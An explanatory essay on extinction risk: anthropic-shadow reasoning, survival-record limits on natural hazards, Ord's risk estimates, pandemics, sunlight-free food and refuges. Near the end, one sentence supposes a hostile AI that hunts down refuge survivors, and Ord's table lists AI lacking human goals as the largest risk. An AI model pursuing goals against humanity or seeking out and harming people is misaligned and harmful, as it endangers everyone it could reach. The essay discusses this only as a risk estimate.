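The second row favours the higher rate by about 4 to 1, which is the effect that the anthropic shadow describes. But the first row favours the lower rate by almost 240 to 1. Together they favour 0.10 by about 61 to 1. No other rate fits the full evidence better, so the best estimate is the observed frequency, 0.10.

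A more general formula in *Anthropic Shadow* itself leads to the same result. It gives the joint chance that observers exist and find a certain number of past disasters. For any fixed deadliness, that chance is highest when the true disaster rate equals the observed one. Unlike the single-event model, the general formula counts survival as part of the evidence.

This also changes the conclusion about events that would certainly kill everyone. Thomas compares a long history without such an event to a coin that lands tails 1,000 times in a row. The chance of heads is probably a little above zero, but there is every reason to think it is small.

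Thomas uses a thought experiment to test whether it matters that we could not have observed our own extinction. Jill, a Martian, studies the Earth from a safe distance. She could have watched a supervolcano wipe out life here, and since none has, she clearly has evidence that such eruptions are rare. Jack, on the Earth, knows the same facts about both planets. The only difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, and Thomas sees no reason why that should affect anyone's estimate of the eruption rate.

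Crisford (2022), in *Against Anthropic Shadow*, had reached a similar conclusion with a game of Russian roulette. One gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other fires once in 1,000. You pick one at random, pull the trigger and survive. In a comment, Jonas Moss argued that you have learned nothing about which gun you hold, since you could not have observed your own death. Crisford replied by adding a second round. A player who keeps the same gun survives both rounds about half the time, while a player who switches survives only about one time in 1,000, because one of the two rounds must be played with the dangerous gun. Moss later withdrew the argument.

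### Does the number of observers matter?

The most disputable part of Thomas's case concerns how many people ever live. A fatal catastrophe reduces that number, and some philosophers think this should affect how we reason about the risk. Suppose you know that the world contains either 10 people or 100, but not which person you are. You then learn your name. The chance of being that person is 1 in 10 in the small world and 1 in 100 in the large one, so learning your name raises the odds of the small world tenfold. Similar reasoning, known as the doomsday argument, suggests that human history will be short.

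Thomas replies that people should match their beliefs to known chances in ordinary situations, where they know who they are. If a coin is fair, they should give heads a probability of one half even if the result will affect how many people live later. Thomas admits that this choice is controversial. Someone who instead matched their beliefs to the known chances before learning who they were could reach a different estimate for Jill, and so for Jack.

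Crisford found that the anthropic shadow would still apply if there were a great many inhabited planets and we treated ourselves as drawn at random only from observers at the same stage of their planet's history. With enough planets, some observers will reach that stage however dangerous the universe is, so their existence is not evidence of safety. But it is hard to define the "same stage" for aliens who evolved differently. If the group includes observers at other stages, the result is the ordinary estimate combined with the doomsday argument.

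Burock (2025) makes a related criticism in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*. The logic of selection applies to anything a filter might have removed, not only to observers, and Burock argues that treating observers as special bypasses established methods of probability.

### How long do observers take to appear?

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues considered another way the survival record might be misleading. Early humans could not date fossils or study extinction. If a species always takes 200,000 years to produce scientists, those scientists will find at least 200,000 years of history behind them, however dangerous their world has been. The team therefore modelled how long a species takes to produce "observers", members who can collect and analyse data on its survival.

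In the simplest model, one chance event, such as a mutation that makes complex language possible, turns early humans into observers. Even if this event is so rare that it would usually take billions of years, the limit of 1 in 87,000 per year rises only to about 1 in 50,000, and the limit of 1 in 14,000 rises to 1 in 12,000.

The effect is small because dangerous worlds produce observers early or not at all. Suppose a species usually lasts 1,000 years and observers usually take a million years to appear. A few species will produce observers before they die out, on average after only about 1,000 years. Their scientists would find a much shorter history than ours do.

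The limit can be much weaker if observers need a fixed amount of time to appear, because only the years after that point count as evidence. If they need 190,000 years, only 10,000 of our 200,000 years count, and the limit rises from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 4,300 per year, or 2.3% per century. If they need the full 200,000 years, our survival so far sets no limit.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think a fixed wait is implausible. At an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 per year, our chance of lasting 200,000 years would be the 1 in 485 million calculated earlier, which they misprint as 1 in 200 million. A fixed wait could explain our long history at that rate only if observers were even less likely than that to appear early. But modern behaviour appeared at widely different times. Symbolic art and fine stone blades became widespread in Europe and western Asia about 45,000 years ago, while parts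 of Africa have evidence of art and advanced tools from as early as 164,000 years ago.

The bias grows with the number of chance events needed for observers to appear. Requiring three slow steps in sequence would loosen the limit about threefold, from 1 in 87,000 to 1 in 30,000, and models with many steps approximate a fixed waiting time. The team needed 16 sequential steps to make a 200,000-year history typical at the strict limit of 1 in 14,000. In that model, the chance of completing all 16 within 100,000 years was less than 0.02%, which the team also considered unrealistic.

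Thomas argues that even a fixed wait would leave the original limits unchanged. The models assume that observers exist and then calculate what the 200,000 years add. But if observers need 200,000 years to appear, their existence shows that the species lasted that long, which is much more likely when the extinction rate is low. The probability of the full evidence is *e*^(−μ*t*) times the chance that observers have appeared by now, given that the species survived. The second factor does not depend on μ, so it does not affect the comparison between rates.

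For natural extinction risk, the dispute changes the limits by less than a factor of two if observers depend on a single chance event, and by up to a factor of about three if they depend on two or three such events. It changes them far more if the time observers take to appear is almost fixed. The extinction rates of other mammals also support a low estimate, and they are less subject to this bias because most of those species played no part in how we became scientists.

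No such check is possible for vacuum decay, because it would destroy the other species and their fossils too. In 1983 Piet Hut and Martin Rees argued that particle accelerators are safe because cosmic rays have struck the Earth and Moon with greater energy for billions of years. Ćirković and colleagues objected that nobody could have survived to observe a disaster. Sandberg suggested on his blog in 2017 relying on the survival of the Moon and other distant objects instead of the Earth. That helps with disasters that would destroy only one world, but not with vacuum decay, which would destroy the distant objects as well.

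Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, looked for evidence that would avoid the problem. The Earth formed relatively late, about 9 billion years after the Big Bang. If vacuum decay were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed earlier, before decay could destroy them. From this they calculated, with 95% confidence, an average interval between decays of at least 2.5 billion years. Thomas, who treats the whole 13.7 billion years of survival as ordinary evidence, gets at least 4.5 billion. Even with the shorter interval, the chance of vacuum decay is at most 1 in 25 million per century.

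## Is natural risk really small beside human-made risk, and what should be done?

In *Human Extinction from Natural Hazard Events*, Sandberg judges that human activities probably pose a far greater extinction risk than natural events do. Much of the case rests on how long people have lived with each danger. Humans have survived alongside asteroids and volcanoes long enough to limit how high the risk from them could plausibly be, but nuclear weapons have existed only since 1945, which is too short a time to support the same inference.

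Those 81 years are too few to give a useful limit on their own. If we again accept a 1 in 10 chance of having survived, the same formula gives a maximum extinction rate of 1 in 35 per year, or about a 94% chance of extinction per century. A record this short can't rule out a huge risk, but it doesn't show that there is one, so anyone who thinks the risk is large needs other evidence.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues roughly estimate the risk of human extinction from nuclear war in 1962, the year of the Cuban missile crisis. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the crisis at between one in three and even. They take the lower figure and suppose that one nuclear war in a thousand would cause human extinction through nuclear winter, the cooling that follows when smoke from burning cities blocks the Sun. This gives a risk of 1/3 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 3,000. That is more than four times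 their most cautious limit on natural risk, 1 in 14,000 per year, and more than 250 times their tightest, 1 in 870,000.

The yearly chance of nuclear war and the chance that such a war causes extinction are both guesses, and 1962 was an unusually dangerous year. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the yearly chance of war must be above 7% for the resulting risk to exceed the cautious limit on natural risk, but only a little above 0.1% to exceed the tightest one. The one-in-a-thousand figure is harder to check than the chance of war. Xia and colleagues (2022) estimated that a war between Russia and the United States could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine. Five billion deaths would still leave about three billion survivors, and other modellers expect less smoke and milder effects.

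Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also cite a 2009 suggestion that human-made warming has a 1% chance of reaching 20 degrees. That estimate now looks too high, because the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change thinks that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would probably warm the planet by 2.5 to 4 degrees.

### Estimates of human-made risk

Most figures for the total human-made risk are personal judgements. The best known are Toby Ord's, from his 2020 book *The Precipice*. They cover existential catastrophes, which include permanent collapse as well as extinction.

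| Source of risk | Ord's estimate for the next century |
| --- | --- |
| Artificial intelligence (AI) that does not share human goals | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroids, volcanoes and exploding stars together | 1 in 10,000 |
| All sources, including some not listed here | 1 in 6 |

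Ord's total is more than 800 times the two natural rows combined, so even if he overstated the human-made risk a hundredfold, it would still be about eight times the natural risk. But most of the total comes from technologies that were still developing when he wrote, whose risks are the hardest to judge.

Other surveys also produced high estimates. Sandberg and Bostrom surveyed participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford, and the median estimate of the chance of human extinction before 2100 was 19%. According to *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?*, the participants put the chance of extinction at 2% for an engineered pandemic and 0.05% for a natural one. Grace and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Depending on the question's wording, 38% to 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or something equally bad.

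Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, considered the 2008 answers highly subjective and also tried other methods. In one model, they started from a published estimate that American research on potential pandemic germs has a 0.002% to 0.1% chance each year of accidentally starting a pandemic. They doubled this to allow for deliberate misuse, then multiplied it by four, assuming that three quarters of the research happens in other countries. This gave a 0.016% to 0.8% chance of a pandemic each year.

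If one in 10,000 such pandemics killed everyone, the extinction risk would be at most 0.008% per century, slightly less than Ord's figure for asteroids, volcanoes and exploding stars. This model leaves out biological weapons programmes and much else, so it doesn't refute the higher estimates, but it shows how much the answer depends on the method.

A limit on natural risk can be drawn from the survival record, but there is no long record against which to test these judgements. Anyone who proposed a natural extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 per year would have to explain how humans survived against odds of 485 million to one. Someone who lowered Ord's figure for AI from one in ten to one in a thousand would face no such test. Dividing a judgement by a statistical limit therefore gives a ratio that looks much more precise than it is.

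### Does the survival record still apply?

Baum accepts that, given humanity's long survival, there is probably no natural hazard that is both highly probable and unsurvivable, but objects to using that survival record to dismiss natural risks today. The harm from a hazard depends on how often it strikes, how many people it reaches and how vulnerable they are. Asteroids hit the Earth about as often as they did 200,000 years ago, but the human population they could harm is now very different.

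Prehistoric people did not depend on a power grid and found their food nearby. Civilisation is about 10,000 years old, and a connected world economy is far younger, so most of the human survival record contains no evidence about how either would cope with a disaster. Baum imagines a future in which nobody grows their own food, followed by a disaster that only subsistence farmers could survive. Their ancestors' long survival would then give people little reason to expect to survive themselves.

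Baum also argues that a collapse of civilisation might matter almost as much as extinction. To compare the two, Baum divides the long-term loss from a collapse by the long-term loss from extinction and calls the result *w*. If survivors were certain to rebuild quickly, *w* would be close to 0, and if they never could, it would be close to 1. The expected loss, measured in extinctions, is then roughly

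*P*(extinction) + *w* × *P*(collapse)

The chance of a super-eruption, for example, may be 1 in 170 per century. If one in ten super-eruptions caused a collapse and *w* were 0.5, the risk of collapse would count the same as a 0.03% risk of extinction per century, even if no eruption ever killed everyone. That is three times Ord's estimate for asteroids, volcanoes and exploding stars together. His estimate already includes permanent collapse, but he thinks survivors would very probably recover, which in Baum's terms means a low *w*.

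Nobody knows how likely humanity would be to survive and recover from a collapse of civilisation. Luisa Rodriguez, in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*, gives reasons to think that the survivors could keep themselves alive. People lived without modern technology for thousands of years in many different climates, and leftover supplies would give survivors time to learn basic skills. Rebuilding an industrial society would be much harder. Baum cites a suggestion that solar storms like the one in 1859, which may recur every 100 to 500 years, could bring down each new civilisation before it was secure.

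Baum suggests that it may help to stop dividing risks into natural and human-made, because people affect the outcome of every hazard in the survey except exploding stars.

Baum makes a strong case against treating natural catastrophes as a minor problem, but a weaker one against the claim that human-made catastrophes are a bigger problem. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics can also cause a collapse, so counting collapses raises both the natural and the human-made risk. Baum does not calculate either risk and concludes only that the natural risk may be larger than other researchers suppose.

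### Pandemics as a test case

Among natural hazards, the survival record is probably least useful for disease. David Manheim argued in 2018 that the risk of an enormous natural pandemic is more uncertain than history or earlier studies suggest. The historical data are biased, and the risk has changed. Air travel raises it, as do factory farms that crowd livestock together and a larger human population that has more contact with wild animals. Vaccines and public health lower it, and nobody has shown which effect is larger.

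Evidence from other species is mildly reassuring about the risk of extinction from disease. *Infectious Disease, Endangerment, and Extinction* reports that conservation biologists usually regard disease as a marginal or contributing cause of extinction. Smith and colleagues reviewed 223 cases in which disease supposedly threatened a critically endangered species, and found no conclusive evidence for the threat in the great majority. But biologists have studied the question little, and humans, unlike those species, can spread disease through air travel.

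The worst epidemics in human history also left survivors. Koch and colleagues (2019) estimate that European diseases killed about 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas, which had no previous exposure to them. The same death rate worldwide today would leave 800 million people alive.

*Assessing global pandemic risks from emerging infectious diseases* (2025) reports published estimates of the existential risk from natural pandemics ranging from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 20,000 per century, and advises scepticism about all of them. Some critics think even the lower estimates are too high. In *Exaggerating the risks, part 13: Ord on biorisk*, the philosopher David Thorstad points out that the chance of an extreme event can easily be one in ten billion or less, and says Ord therefore needs a solid argument for his estimate of 1 in 10,000.

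Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply to Manheim that if natural disease now had a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone each year, most of that risk would be due to human activity. Humanity's survival record limits the past annual risk to at most 1 in 14,000 on the loosest limit and 1 in 870,000 on the tightest. Modern conditions would therefore have multiplied the risk at least 14 times on the loosest limit and 870 times on the tightest, so human activity would account for at least 93% or 99.9% of the present risk, respectively.

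That reply settles who is responsible for the extra risk, but it doesn't show that the risk is low. An 870-fold increase may be plausible, because a germ that once had almost no chance of reaching every band of hunter-gatherers might now reach nearly everyone. Someone deciding whether to pay for vaccines or better masks needs to know how large the risk is, and gains little from knowing whether it counts as natural.

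Sandberg's caveats about human activity and today's unusual population allow for much of this criticism. Baum's objection therefore applies more to quoting 0.15% as a limit for today's world than to Sandberg's more cautious wording.

### Feeding people without sunlight

Protecting people doesn't require knowing how natural risk compares with human-made risk. Sandberg recommends working on pathways that several risks share. *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) groups asteroid impacts and large eruptions with nuclear war, because all three can block sunlight. A second group, which also mixes natural and human causes, contains disasters that knock out electricity and industry, such as solar storms, cyberattacks, or a pandemic so deadly that people stop going to work.

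Stored food would help at first, but storing enough for several dark years would be expensive. The alternative is to make food in ways that need little or no sunlight. Jehn and colleagues mention converting paper mills, biorefineries and breweries. A paper mill already processes wood and straw on a large scale, and enzymes can turn the cellulose in these materials into edible sugar. Sugar supplies energy but no protein, fat or vitamins, so it could only be part of a diet.

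These factories would need electricity, spare parts and transport, so a plan that worked after an eruption could fail after a nuclear war that also destroyed the grid. Governments would have to identify suitable factories and test converting them beforehand, because stored food would last only a limited time.

Jehn and colleagues also drew on 152 documents to look for the places best able to withstand a global catastrophe. They found no place that was resilient to everything. Australia did best across the widest range of disasters, but even it would depend on trade and cooperation. The factors cited most often were isolation, self-sufficiency in food, good government and decentralisation. The evidence for them varies, because the team counted any factor that at least one document linked to resilience, even on purely theoretical grounds.

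### Refuges

A refuge would have to hold enough people that bad luck alone would be unlikely to wipe them out. An online comment, probably by Sandberg, described a simulation in which a group with birth and death rates like those of modern Sri Lanka needed about 4,500 people for a 90% chance of lasting 1,000 years.

The simulation then added bad years, with a 1 in 15 chance each year of doubling the death rate and a 1 in 150 chance of multiplying it by ten. Even a group of 5,000 people had only about a 50% chance of lasting. With the lower death rates of modern Sweden, the chance was about 60%. A population growing at 2% a year needed only about 500 people to start with. The model left out inbreeding, which would lower the chance of survival. Some doomed groups lasted for centuries, so a refuge could look successful for generations and still fail.

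The comment also asked whether one large refuge is better than several small ones. In the simulation, the chance of lasting rose roughly in proportion to the starting population, up to several thousand people. Call that chance *k* per person. If *N* people are divided equally among *R* refuges, each refuge succeeds with probability *kN*/*R*, and the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *kN*/*R*)^*R*

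If *k* = 1/10,000, a single refuge of 5,000 people has a 50% chance of success. If the same people are split into ten refuges of 500, each has a 5% chance, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 40%. The average number of successful refuges is 0.5 either way, but with ten refuges, more than one sometimes succeeds when one would have been enough.

The formula leaves out local disasters, such as a fire or an outbreak that destroys only one refuge. If each refuge had a 50% chance of being lost this way, one refuge would succeed 25% of the time and ten would succeed 22% of the time. The single refuge still does slightly better because the formula assumes that every extra person adds equally to a group's chances.

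That assumption fails for large groups, so several refuges are much better than one when there are enough people to fill them. Suppose 50,000 people in one refuge were certain to survive unless a local disaster struck, and the chance of that was 50%. If they were split into ten refuges of 5,000, each refuge would have a 25% chance of surviving, and the chance that at least one survived would be 94%. The formula also ignores that survivors could join up later. In a mailing-list post, *homo sapiens as endangered species*, Sandberg (2011) suggested keeping people apart during some kinds of disaster and bringing them together afterwards, as long as nobody was carrying a disease.

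Sandberg thought a refuge for more than 2,000 people was feasible, though not easy, and would need enough food to last through a collapse in farming of ten years or more. Feeding 2,000 people for ten years, at about 600 grams of dry grain per person per day, would take about 4,400 tonnes. He also considered existing places that could serve as refuges. A nuclear submarine offers excellent protection, but its crew of about 140 is too small and has too few women. Isolated peoples often know how to hunt or farm, but a change in climate could ruin them. Antarctic research stations have modern equipment but depend on outside supplies.

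Survivors would eventually have to farm again, which takes seeds and skill. They might also lose knowledge over the generations, since a small population has too few people to practise and teach every craft. Sandberg noted that even Stone Age technology seems to need a reasonably large population. He took the population of England and Wales during the Industrial Revolution, five to seven million, as a probable upper limit on what an industrial society needs.

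Whole regions can act as refuges during a pandemic. The Society for Risk Analysis's *How Will Humans Survive a Global Catastrophe?* (2022) describes work by Baum and Adams on China and Western Australia, which kept COVID-19 largely out for long periods while continuing to trade. Both had centralised governments and were well able to isolate themselves. They opened up in 2022, so they are evidence that a region can hold out for two years against a moderately deadly disease, but they don't show that it could hold out indefinitely against a much worse one.

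Sandberg expected refuges to work against pandemics, nuclear winter and most natural disasters, but probably not against deliberate threats such as a hostile AI, which could seek out the survivors. If Ord is right about where most of the risk lies, refuges would do little to reduce the largest part of it.

### Why governments do too little

Sandberg says protection is in short supply partly because most of the people who would benefit are not yet born, and this applies strongly to refuges. In *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, Beckstead (2015) concluded that well-stocked shelters with trained staff would be poor value per life saved but could be very good value per future generation they allowed to exist, so a government that considers only its present citizens has little reason to build them.

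Many voters may see it the same way. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, found that people in Britain and the United States wanted to prevent extinction, but did not generally think it uniquely bad compared with a disaster that killed nearly everyone. More people thought it was uniquely bad when the researchers asked them to consider the long-term consequences.

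Experience of smaller disasters can also mislead. In an essay on cognitive biases, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that people treat the worst hazard they have experienced as the worst that can happen. He gives the example of dams, which make floods rarer but encourage people to build on land that the remaining floods can reach. Each flood can then do so much more damage that average yearly damage rises.

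Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think limited money may do more good against human-made risks than natural ones. Emergency food production partly avoids that choice, because it would help after either an eruption or a nuclear war. Jehn and colleagues recommend national risk assessments and international agreements on preparing for such disasters, which could make it harder for countries to leave the cost to others. They also cite a proposal for parliamentary commissioners for extreme risk, who could represent people too young to vote or not yet born.
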